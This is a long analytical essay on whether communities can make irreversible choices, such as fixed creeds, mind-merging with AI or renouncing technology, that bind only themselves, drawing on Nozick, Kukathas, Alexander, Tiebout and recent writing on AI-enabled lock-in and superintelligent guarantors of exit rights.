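# Exit rights and confining irreversible choices to the groups that make them

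## What does it mean to keep an irreversible choice within one group?

Communities make rules for their own members, and some intend their rules to last forever. Political theorists have long asked how far communities may go in doing this, and one common answer relies heavily on members being free to leave if they cannot accept the rules. The question has taken a new form in writing about superintelligence, which here means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in every field. Suppose such a system had the power to protect people from one another and the job of keeping humanity's options open while people work out what they value. Some communities would still want to close some of their own options permanently.

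Irreversible choices pose a dilemma for the guarantor, the authority (here usually a superintelligence) that protects the borders between groups and the right to leave them. If it forbids all such choices, it overrides some people's deepest commitments, because a vow means little if someone else can always cancel it. If it permits them, the options it exists to protect may disappear one community at a time, and some of the people who lose them will be children who had no say. An obvious compromise is to let groups bind only themselves, but this depends on whether they can do so, and for which choices.

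Three imagined communities serve as examples throughout. The fixed-creed community writes its religious or political creed into AI systems that enforce the creed and never revise it. Some members might go further, like the believer described in philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), who alters their own mind so that no new evidence could shake their faith. The merging community joins its members' minds with AI. After some years, it may be hard to distinguish a member's mind from the AI, and harder still to separate the two. The low-technology community permanently bars advanced technology for itself and its descendants. It could apparently take up the technology again, so its choice is irreversible only if something stops it from doing so.

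### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which some value, rule or institution can no longer change, or will almost certainly persist for a very long time. The two halves of that definition reflect a disagreement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), find this hard to apply, because an AI system designed to dislike a certain change could perhaps, in some sense, make it but never will. They instead define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature locks in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards.

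They admit that their definition does not separate a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument. This is a considerable drawback for small groups. Under the definition, a low-technology community whose members reconsider its ban in every generation, and predictably keep it, looks just like one whose members are unable to lift it. A guarantor would presumably want to treat the two quite differently.

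Local lock-in binds one group and leaves everyone else free to choose differently. How free the group's members are depends on exit. A formal exit right is a rule that nobody may force a person to stay in a group. A person has realistic exit if they can conceive of leaving, can afford and survive it, and have somewhere to go. A group can fully respect the formal right even when most of its members have no realistic exit.

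### How advanced AI makes lock-in feasible

Attempts at permanence have usually failed. Hitler's Reich, for example, was meant to last a thousand years but lasted twelve. Finnveden and colleagues attribute such failures to outside interference, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and internal rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove nearly all of these causes, even without superintelligence. They define AGI as AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

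Scriptures and constitutions already help religions and states to last, because people can copy the texts unchanged, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). But a text records little of what its writers thought, so nobody can now find out what the writers of the Bible would have thought about a dilemma raised by a new technology. A stored mind could give an answer. It might be an emulation of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had spent a long time questioning the founders about edge cases. The fixed-creed community could keep such a mind as its judge.

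The stored values then have to survive copying, and digital error correction is mainly what protects them. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a one in a thousand chance of corruption before the next check. With three copies, a majority vote has about a three in a million chance of choosing the wrong version. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred million. These figures assume that errors strike each copy independently. A meteor that hits the data centre could destroy every copy there at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

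An institution also needs staff. Human officials die and have aims of their own. AI systems do not age, and they need not have private aims if their builders can align them, meaning give them the goals the builders intend. Death may matter less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Loyalty probably matters more, because a regime whose soldiers and police are aligned AI systems does not have to fear that they will stage a coup.

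Drift is harder to rule out. Error correction protects data from damage, but a working AI system has to learn, and learning might shift its values even when every computation runs correctly. The institution can often reset its systems to a tested state. For a difficult decision, it can start a fresh copy of the original judge, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It can also give many copies the facts in different orders and compare their verdicts. MacAskill likens this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider troubling arguments, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether.

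Finnveden and colleagues claim that an institution of this kind could pursue its values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long without growth or new technology, and a society that gives these up can quite easily keep its values from changing. This gives the low-technology community an advantage. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside alien civilisations, but the only estimate they treat as robust is a probability of at least 20 percent.

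The claim depends on demanding conditions. Someone has to solve the alignment problem, though the solution can be very expensive and only has to work for AI systems of roughly human level. A large majority of the world's economic and military power has to back the institution, so that nobody can overthrow it. No more powerful alien civilisation can arrive. The claim is also about feasibility, with only a brief discussion of whether people would want to build such an institution. Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the long-run effects of AI, makes a similar case that a mostly digital society could stay stable for billions of years, but the title of his essay, *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, suggests that he puts limited weight on it.

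### From the whole world to one group

The argument does not carry over directly to a single community, because it does not dominate the world. MacAskill thinks that one country could lock itself in by the same methods, but that this would last indefinitely only if the country became globally dominant or could keep a stable share of power. Few groups in the past could count on either. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Outsiders can also unsettle a community without threatening it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were so obviously richer and happier. Competition may have the same effect over time. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other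 than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a LessWrong discussion of MacAskill's work, predicted that those who lock themselves in will lose to those who keep the ability to change.

If a guarantor protects every group's borders, a rigid community no longer has to outcompete its rivals, or even keep up with them. The guarantor gives it the security that a world-dominating institution has to provide for itself. Local lock-in could therefore become much easier than it has ever been, and it might last about as long as the guarantor does. The guarantor's own permanence is a separate problem.

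Finnveden and colleagues list escape among the few things that a dominant institution would need to control, since people who settled beyond its reach could build a rival. A community protected by a guarantor doesn't have this military reason to stop people from leaving. It may have other reasons, but in principle it can be permanent and still let its members leave.

### What an open option is worth

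Economists can calculate the value of delaying a decision. *Option Value, an Introductory Guide* uses an example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there forever. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected value of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the expected value is $773. The option to wait is therefore worth $173, even though the firm forgoes a year's sale, because the firm never gets stuck with a factory that makes $100 widgets.

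Delaying an irreversible choice gains nothing if the delay brings no new information, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Keeping an option open also has value only if somebody can use it later. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this point about human extinction: the inhabitants of a terrible future could in theory choose to end it, but they are very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation. Similarly, a procedure for amending a community's fixed creed would have little value if the community raised nobody who would think of using it.

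The factory example also leaves out that permanence can be valuable in itself, which the three communities might insist on. The firm wants money and would undo a bad purchase if it could, but a religious community may want its choice to be permanent. Binding oneself also has secular uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could let people make agreements that hold indefinitely, even if both parties come to regret them. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some AI-enforced treaties, though not necessarily everlasting ones, because such treaties would avoid the waste of conflict. So option value is a reason against irreversible choices, but other reasons sometimes outweigh it.

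Keeping options open is also part of a broader proposal about what to aim for. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses the title word for a transitional condition in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. A society could get itself into a good position without knowing its destination, much as a teenager who has little idea what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill's provisional list of what this might involve includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, "preserving optionality" so that a wide variety of futures remain possible, and ways of making decisions that help people realise what they value as fully as possible. The last two are compatible for most people, but they conflict for the three communities because these communities value closing an option.

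One could try to avoid the conflict by postponing every irreversible choice. MacAskill and Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from calamity, in which humanity debates what a flourishing society would be. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* takes this to mean a time without irreversible decisions, and warns that the restrictions could make people worse at thinking, since practical problems and competition help keep reasoning honest. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously difficult to reverse, and preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the objection that making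 the world safe would itself require large irreversible decisions, for instance about global governance and space. If these critics are even partly right, a guarantor cannot forbid everything irreversible and has to decide which irreversible choices it can tolerate.

### Four tests of a confined choice

A natural place to draw the line is around the people who choose. On this view, an irreversible choice, even a foolish one, stays within a group if it passes the four tests below. The following sections describe how a world of many self-governing communities, sometimes called an archipelago, might work, and then examine each test in turn.

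1. Everyone whom the choice bound at the outset agreed to it. This is less simple than a vote, because lock-in may have no date. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for ten years, use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then for forty. A community could entrench its creed in the same way without ever asking its members whether they wanted it to be permanent.

2. Those people can leave, in the realistic sense as well as the formal one. The merging community makes this awkward, since a member may have to leave behind part of what they now think with.

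3. Outsiders keep their options. Effects on people outside the group are spillovers, and some choices that a group makes alone have very large ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the case of a country that irrevocably commits itself to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation also hurts the country itself. Everyone else then has to live with that commitment.

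4. The choice does not trap later members, meaning people whom the group bears, makes or raises after the choice. They never agreed to anything, so the first test cannot protect them, and a right to leave may not help them much either. With enough technology, MacAskill expects, parents could choose the preferences of their offspring. The fixed-creed community could then raise children who are free to go and have no capacity to want to. He adds a worry about what everyone would lose: if moral progress depends on new people whose views nobody has fixed in advance, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did, a generation that designs its successors may bring that progress to an end.

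## How would a world of self-governing communities work?

The archipelago model of many self-governing communities is decades older than the current debate about superintelligence. The philosopher Robert Nozick set out the best-known version in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The political theorist Chandran Kukathas and the blogger Scott Alexander later proposed other versions, and economists reached something similar by asking how towns should decide what to spend. None of them considered choices that might last for millions of years. Much of what they say depends on people being able to try a way of life and switch if they dislike it.

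### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, inhabitants included, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere can leave for a world of their own, whose inhabitants can leave in turn. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would prefer. This rules out many worlds, such as one where you are an absolute monarch living off everyone else, because your subjects would leave together for a world without you.

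The exercise would fail if you could imagine people who wanted nothing more than to be your slaves, because they would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids a creator to give the inhabitants a desire to stay, or a history that the creator knows will produce one.

In real life, associations take the place of imagined worlds. People found communities, join those that will accept them, and leave if they find something better. A minimal state above the communities protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. Nozick calls this a framework for utopia because people can attempt many different utopias inside it.

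Nozick doubts that any single society could suit everyone. He names more than thirty people, including Socrates, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Elizabeth Taylor, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. Even people who share values give them different weights, and no society can realise every value at once, so a single society would impose a compromise that many of its members would not have chosen. Even if one society were best for everyone, Nozick argues, human beings are too complicated for anyone to work out that society in advance. He thinks it is better to let many communities try different patterns and let people abandon the ones they find unsatisfactory, much as evolution discards variants. Unlike evolution, the framework also lets people return to a discarded pattern if conditions change.

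The communities need not be free. *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a summary from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, gives the example of Amish communities that do without electricity. Outsiders may think such a life is worse, but on Nozick's view they have no grounds for forbidding it as long as the communities hold nobody captive. A commune can also refuse to let a member stay while opting out of equal sharing. Nozick admits that this becomes harsher when a community changes its rules, because telling someone not to join is easier to defend than telling a person who has spent most of their life there to leave. He suggests that people could join under a contract that entitles them to compensation, which they could use to leave, if the community later departs from an agreed structure.

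Contracts can also restrict exit. Nozick thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, so presumably it would also let them sign away the right to leave a community. The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, finds conflicting answers in Nozick's book about whether such a contract could be enforced. Under Nozick's theory of rights, a community may hold a member to a contract to stay. But Nozick meant his argument about utopia to stand without that theory, and the argument implies that members should be free to leave when they no longer want to stay, despite the contract. If the fixed-creed community had its founders sign for life, it could hold them to that under the theory of rights but not under the argument about utopia.

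Bader also argues that staying shows a community suits its members only if they could move without difficulty or loss and nobody is using force. People may also stay because they wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, cannot coordinate a move with others, or lack the willpower to leave. A state that wanted people to end up in communities they prefer might therefore have to do more than Nozick's minimal state does, for example by making it easier to move.

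Another difficulty seems more serious for irreversible choices. Bader points out that the utopia argument considers only whether people's preferences match their communities, not how they formed those preferences. A community could succeed by brainwashing everyone who disliked it. Nozick excluded this in the thought experiment, where creators may not design contented slaves, but the real-world framework has no matching rule. Under his theory of rights, a community may not brainwash an adult by force, but a believer apparently may alter their own mind so that their faith can never waver.

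### Kukathas's islands

Nozick's state exists to protect individual rights, whereas Kukathas starts from toleration. Andrew Norton explains the argument in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review of Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago*. Forcing diverse groups into a common culture leads to conflict, sometimes violent, and makes people act against their consciences, which causes such anguish that some would rather die. Kukathas concludes that people should be free to associate with others who share their beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs freely. He compares these associations to islands and the liberal society to the sea between them. The society is liberal because people can form associations and move between them, even if life within every association is illiberal.

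Many liberals want more than this. Will Kymlicka, Kukathas's main opponent, values toleration because it supports autonomy, so he would not tolerate a group that denied girls an education. Kukathas doubts that autonomy matters so much. He describes a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his area and may be poorly placed to evaluate his beliefs. But he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests the fisherman may have an interest in being shielded from challenges to his worldview.

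In this theory, a group's leaders have authority over its members because the members acquiesce, whether or not the rules are just or anyone formally agreed to them. This is a much lower bar than requiring the consent of everyone whom an irreversible choice binds. But leaders lose their authority if their followers stop obeying them. The fixed-creed community could escape this check by having AI systems enforce its rules, since the AI systems would not need the members' cooperation. Members could then withdraw their acquiescence only by leaving, so the theory would depend even more on exit.

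Kukathas thinks the freedom to leave is enough. Norton accepts illiberal groups but wants leaving to be a real option, which in modern Western countries means at least that everyone gets an education and can earn a living outside the group. He would also have the state step in when parents refuse medical care for a child. He warns that without such measures the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas himself quotes. Kukathas replies that state intervention has often failed. Norton takes those failures as a reason for caution, and I think the historical argument would weaken further if a superintelligence could intervene more competently than states have, although the argument from conscience does not depend on competence.

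### Alexander's UniGov

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) proposes self-governing communities in response to a problem with the liberal rule that people may do anything that does not harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule permits tobacco billboards, even if they lead more people to smoke. If it includes indirect damage to the culture, every faction can call its opponents' way of life harmful, and the fights over whose values to enforce begin again. Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice advocates, strict libertarians, and dieters who want a community without open boxes of donuts can all leave to live by their own charters.

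The wizard then sets up a central government, UniGov. It first has to prevent war, so every community contributes to a single army that defeats anyone who invades a neighbour. The army also backs UniGov when it makes a community stop activities that threaten the others, such as emitting carbon.

UniGov also blocks unwanted media. Each community decides how much information it receives from outside, and nobody may broadcast to it against its wishes or bring televisions into a community that lives without modern technology. The low-technology community would welcome this rule, but the fixed-creed community could use it to keep its members from hearing about other ways to live, which works against UniGov's next two tasks.

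One of these is to protect the right to leave. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov destroys the city of any community that tries to coerce people into staying. The other concerns children, who may not know that they can leave or may feel that leaving would betray their families. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child takes a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them. These are minimum standards, rules that the guarantor enforces inside every community, whatever its members want.

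People who leave need somewhere to go, so UniGov runs a neutral capital that admits anyone. UniGov's last task is to discourage opportunistic moves. For example, parents might settle in a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children have grown up. UniGov could charge them extra tax in their new home. Alexander suggests that UniGov keep this money, because paying it to the old community could be objectionable. A lesbian who had fled a Christian community, for instance, might end up funding it.

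UniGov seems to do more than Alexander suggests when he compares it to Nozick's minimal state and says that it does very little. The class helps people imagine leaving, the ticket makes leaving affordable, and the capital gives them somewhere to go. Together, these provide much of what makes a formal right to exit realistic to use. A minimal state would provide none of them by default.

Even so, people might not use their right to leave. Alexander observes that Americans can move between fifty states with quite different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons. Property, friends, family and jobs keep them in place. EverythingWrongWithSSC, a critic on the forum LessWrong, expects that people facing a conflict or a punishment would keep leaving to start new islands, until many communities had only one or two members. The critic also expects that the need to produce food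 and other goods would favour large communities, and that people would put up with oppression to keep the goods they wanted.

The same critic asks who would control UniGov's army and choose its teachers. Kukathas, who discusses Nozick's framework in the chapter *E pluribus plurum*, has a related worry. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, an essay on his criticism, he objects that a state has its own interests and would spoil the framework it is meant to protect. A superintelligent guarantor would face the same objection.

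### Towns and overlapping governments

The economist Charles Tiebout developed a more precise model of sorting in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Economists had argued that no market could reveal how much people want public goods, because anyone can understate their wishes and let others pay. Tiebout replied that people reveal their wishes for local public goods by choosing where to live. A family with children may pick a suburb that spends heavily on schools, while someone else picks one with a municipal golf course. If enough towns offer different combinations of services and taxes, people can sort themselves without agreeing.

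Tiebout was open about how many assumptions this requires. He assumed that people know what every town offers and move freely to the one that suits them best. There are many towns to choose from, and no town's services help or harm people in another. Everyone lives on dividends, so nobody has to live near a job. Each town has an ideal size and tries to attract or discourage newcomers to reach it.

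In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Robert Warren considered real urban regions with many overlapping governments, which reformers often wanted to merge into one. They argued that such a region could work as a polycentric order, in which many independent centres of decision govern under some shared rules. The governments can compete, sign contracts with one another and take their disputes to a common authority. Lakewood, a city in California, for example, bought many of its services from Los Angeles County instead of producing them itself.

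They handle spillovers by fitting the size of the government to the size of the problem. A neighbourhood can run its own park, but a body that deals with air pollution should cover the area the pollution reaches. People therefore live under several governments at once, whereas residents of Alexander's islands mostly live under one. This suggests that an irreversible choice could be confined by subject as well as by group. Members of the fixed-creed community might bind themselves permanently on worship and leave policing or trade to bodies that can still change. This would be much harder for the merging community, because a change to a person's mind affects everything they do.

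### A hundred people and one policy

Suppose that 100 people split 60 to 40 over a policy. Majority rule leaves 40 of them living under a policy they oppose, unless they can form their own community. Now suppose that they do, and a tenth of each side later changes its mind, six people in the larger community and four in the smaller. If the policy is reversible and these ten can move, they switch communities, leaving 58 and 42 members, and everyone is satisfied again. If the choice has made it impossible to move, the ten are stuck with a policy they now oppose.

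Ten is still far fewer than the 42 who would now be dissatisfied under majority rule. But the advantage shrinks if people keep changing their minds. The table shows how many of the 100 would live under a policy they oppose if a random tenth of each side switched every round.

| Arrangement | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One community, majority rule | 40 | 42 | 47 | 49 |
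| Two communities, free movement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two communities, no movement | 0 | 10 | 34 | 45 |

Irreversible sorting does worse when opinion moves steadily against the larger community's policy than when people switch at random. Majority rule can eventually change the policy for everyone, but the locked community cannot change its own. Once more than 30 of its 60 members have turned against the policy, irreversible sorting leaves more people dissatisfied than majority rule would.

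The result is different again if only one of the choices is permanent. Suppose the 60 merge with AI and the 40 do not. The 40 can still merge later, but nobody who has merged can go back. If a tenth of the unmerged join in every round, only about 14 of the original 40 remain after ten rounds, even though nobody was forced to merge. Births could replace those who leave, so the smaller community need not disappear. But movement in only one direction could gradually remove an option that the guarantor meant to preserve.

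### Which assumptions fail when choices are permanent

These models can accommodate permanent rules. Tiebout treats each town's taxes and services as more or less fixed and lets people move between towns. A fixed-creed community could therefore fit his model quite well, provided its members could always leave. A choice that makes membership permanent, as well as the rules, is a problem for the models. This makes the merging community a harder case than the fixed-creed community, at least if the fixed-creed community doesn't interfere with its members' minds.

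Nozick's method of finding out which communities are good also depends on exit, because it removes bad communities when their members leave. A community whose members cannot leave will survive however bad it is, especially if a guarantor protects its borders. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from its survival about whether to join.

Permanent choices also make the assumption of full knowledge far more demanding. In Tiebout's model, people need to know what each town offers now, and someone who makes a mistake can move again. A person making a permanent choice would need to know how it will turn out and what they will want decades later. Nozick recommends experiments because people lack this kind of knowledge, but a choice that nobody can undo is a poor experiment for the person who makes it. A guarantor might reasonably want irreversible communities to start small so that people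 who wait can learn from those who went first, though this would not help the first members.

Both models also take people's preferences as given. This simplification is acceptable when someone is choosing between a golf course and a better school. It fails if the choice changes what people want, because almost any community could then satisfy its members by changing their preferences, or by raising children who could not want anything else.

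Alexander's UniGov can deal with spillovers by ordering a community to stop polluting, and a polycentric order can create a new body when a new problem appears. Both remedies come after somebody has noticed the harm, and they work only if the community can still change course. If a choice is irreversible, the guarantor would have to judge its spillovers beforehand, when it might have little evidence about them.

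## What arrangements have been proposed for a world with superintelligence?

Several writers have designed worlds of separate communities for a future with superintelligence. Alexander's islands shared a sea and a central government, but some newer designs separate communities by billions of light years or by the boundaries of a simulation. More separation makes it easier for a group to live as it likes, but usually harder for anyone to leave. Most of these writers were not thinking mainly about irreversible choices, so their rules about leaving are often vague or missing.

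### Separation by distance

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous kh, proposes the most complete separation. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI system improving itself very fast.) kh asks anyone who lets AI outgrow humanity to preserve the option for every person now alive to move to a galaxy where AI does nothing except enforce a ban on AI. Those who go would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions adjusted to work without the many people who stayed behind.

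kh takes consent more seriously than most writers on the subject. AI must not manipulate people before they decide, and should undo any manipulation that has already happened. Ideally it would put the question to the version of the person who lived before AGI.

After that, nothing from the rest of the universe may affect the galaxy, and its people should probably be unable to see out. Nobody would rescue them if they were about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens, or stop them if they became fascist or practiced torture on a vast scale. One AI system would remain to interpret and enforce the ban, and it would probably have to stay more capable than the humans there forever. kh is unsure whether the ban should cover mind uploads, or people who slowly add technology to their brains until it does most of the thinking, and would leave many such questions to the AI. This design would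 give the low-technology community almost exactly what it wants, except that a superintelligence would decide what counts as forbidden technology.

kh argues that the proposal would need only a small part of the available resources. kh estimates that there are on the order of ten reachable galaxies for each living person, and would call the transition to advanced AI a massive failure if each person did not control at least a thousandth of an equal share, or a hundredth of a galaxy. With that minimum, a hundred people could pool their shares and claim a whole galaxy.

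The figure of ten depends on counting small galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that about 170 billion bright galaxies formed within the observable universe, and its star counts imply that our radio signals will only ever reach about one in thirty of the observable stars. If the same fraction applies to galaxies, fewer than six billion bright ones are within reach. That is less than one per person, and about 1,500 people would have to pool their shares. *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z &lt; 8 and its Implications* (2016) counts more than a trillion galaxies when it includes small ones, which gives roughly five per person. The difference hardly matters for kh's main proposal, which needs only one galaxy for everybody who wants to go.

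Distance could also replace some of the enforcement. kh suggests choosing a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe hides everyone else from it, though the settlers might have to spend a very long time frozen first. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats reachable distance as a limited resource, which a mission uses up both by travelling and by waiting for messages from home. A traveller who left today at the speed of light could reach only places that are now within 16.6 billion light years. Eventually every galaxy that gravity does not bind to our own small group will move out of reach. A right to leave a distant galaxy therefore expires, whatever the guarantor intends. To keep exit open indefinitely, a guarantor would have to keep communities within one gravitationally bound group, and give up most of the space that makes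 these proposals seem to require little sacrifice.

kh offers some variants. The ban could last 100 or 1,000 years, which would let people take up AI after much more thought, and would spare the author of the ban from having to define AI for all time. Alternatively, a person could branch into two copies, one of whom goes while the other stays. Copying makes the decision far easier, because the person doing the choosing gives up neither life. The copy in the galaxy is still there for good, however, and may come to wish that they were the other one.

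kh does not expect any of this to happen, and thinks that nobody should let an AI system improve itself in this way at all. The proposal is partly a test for people who are more optimistic. If they trust such a system to look after humanity, they should also trust it to keep this one promise for trillions of years. A reader who replied to the post had a different worry, that humanity would split into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person could tolerate. This reader would rather shield people from AI while keeping them together.

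*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, also relies on distance but lets ordinary life stay where it is. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children or going to parties, from exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern things near Earth and need only a modest amount of them. Exotic values call for as much matter and energy as possible, and its location hardly matters. Suppose each side values all of its preferred region at 100 and all of the other region at 1. Each side gets 100 if it takes the whole of its preferred region, compared with 50.5 if they split both regions equally.

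The essay describes ten hypothetical levels extending outward from Earth. The innermost is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Levels further out include lives that last for centuries, mechanical bodies and simulated worlds, and the outermost level may contain nobody, only matter arranged to maximise some value. When asked whether someone who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, the author replied that this seemed a plausible bargain. The merging community would presumably have to leave too, losing its home but gaining far more space than it could use on Earth.

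The author puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5 percent, by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises: that resources go to whoever values them most (75 percent), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence (50 percent), that their holders continue to want different things (45 percent), and that the division lasts (30 percent). A commenter objected that some people's ideals are harmful to others wherever they live. Someone who sees nature as a pit of suffering, for example, may be unable to accept a world that preserves it. The author thinks such people usually care more about distant resources than about Earth, but concedes that somebody would lose out where there are rival claims to a holy site such as the Temple Mount.

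A more serious difficulty for exit is that the design needs firewalls, which stop information about the outer levels from reaching the inner ones. They are meant to keep ordinary concerns from feeling trivial beside cosmic projects, and to prevent outsiders from changing people's values with offers and arguments, or just by making their existence known. But people cannot plan to leave for a place they have never heard of, so the firewalls also remove one of the conditions of realistic exit.

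Some people defend this kind of protection as a moral right to normalcy, a right to keep living an ordinary life in a biological body on Earth. The North Sentinelese, who reject contact with anyone outside their island in the Bay of Bengal, are a difficult real-world case. A superintelligence could leave them alone for as long as they would have survived by themselves, or until the last stars burn out, or it could offer them everything it has. One view is that the right belongs to each islander rather than to the culture, so each should make an informed choice. Offering that choice today would cause disruption that would probably make the islanders' lives worse, but a superintelligence might be able to avoid this. A more cautious view is that outsiders should help only those who ask, perhaps with a mathematics textbook or a way to leave. This respects islanders who want to be left alone,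 but does little for any who would want to leave if they knew there was somewhere to go.

### Separation by simulation

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes that a superintelligence run a separate simulated universe for each person and continually adjust it to that person's wishes. People could enter as digital copies, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. According to Yampolskiy, aligning an AI system with humanity would otherwise require its builders to learn what each person values, combine those values, and encode the result. He thinks combining them is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, and separate universes would make that step unnecessary.

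Giving each person their own simulated world would remove nearly all conflict over how to live. Someone could be a king, a slave or a villain in a world whose other inhabitants are characters without minds. The physical world would still need protection from people who wanted to stop others from living as they chose and might try to sabotage their simulations. Yampolskiy also mentions an undo button for experiences people regret, which few choices in the physical world have.

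Users could visit one another's simulated universes and live together if they accepted a common set of values. A shared world suits each of them less well, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option. This gives them a clear right to leave other people, but it is more doubtful that they could leave simulated life altogether. Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for users to forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing is real, but a person who has forgotten this cannot ask to leave. He suggests measuring satisfaction by letting users try other simulations or watch recordings of themselves from outside. A guarantor could build on that by restoring people's memories from time to time and asking whether they want to go back in.

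The design works less well for groups. Members of the fixed-creed community presumably want to worship with real people, so they would have to share a world, which would bring back the disagreements that private universes were supposed to end. A believer could have a private world full of simulated believers, but might not think of it as a community. Yampolskiy claims his solution is better for everyone except people who want others to be less satisfied. That seems too strong, since many people care about living in the real world, and he leaves open how living in a "fake" world would affect their wellbeing.

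### Borders that people can cross

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) asks what could go wrong with Nozick's framework after AGI. It describes communities by their cultural integrity and permeability. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life going, both by raising children in it and by absorbing newcomers. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Combining high and low values of each gives four possible futures.

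| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Enclosure: each community is sealed and nobody can move | Meta-utopia: distinct communities last, and people move between them |
| **Weak cultures** | Collapse: communities lose their identities and nothing new arises | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye wants strong cultures with open borders. He calls enclosure a set of "localised lock-ins" and treats it as a catastrophe. His term implies more than "local lock-in" does in this report, because it also means that members cannot leave. A community with a permanent creed would count as a strong culture with open borders if its members could leave, so he does not object to permanent creeds themselves. He would count the inability to move as a loss even if every sealed community were good and everyone happened to live in the right one.

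His minimum standards are freedom to leave, freedom to enter, and some way for dissatisfied people to found new communities. Ramsahoye points out that existing states own the vast majority of land, so people today can rarely start their own society. Freedom to enter is more troublesome. Nozick let communities refuse newcomers, and the low-technology community would soon have to do so if enough people who wanted phones arrived. Strong cultures and open borders also may not be able to coexist for long, since, as Aaron Aggarwal notes in his part of the article, the barriers that protect a culture can also trap its members.

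Ramsahoye considers charter cities, which are new cities with some of their own laws, to be the closest existing thing to a right to found communities. *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes several such attempts. In 2023 Buterin brought roughly 200 people to Montenegro to live for two months in a temporary town called Zuzalu. He expects three kinds of project to grow out of such experiments: "tribes" that share a culture across many countries, "hubs" that give a tribe a permanent place to live, and "zones" where a country allows different laws.

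Some of Buterin's observations help show how small a community can be. Longyearbyen, in the far north of Norway, has about 2,600 people and supports a school, a hospital, an airport and around ten restaurants. Próspera, a zone in Honduras, had about 100 residents when he visited, and one restaurant within walking distance of where he stayed. Groups that want to live apart may therefore need a few thousand members unless they depend on a nearby city or on AI systems that do most of the work. A superintelligence would probably lower that number greatly, making it easier to found a community and also for a very small group to cut itself off.

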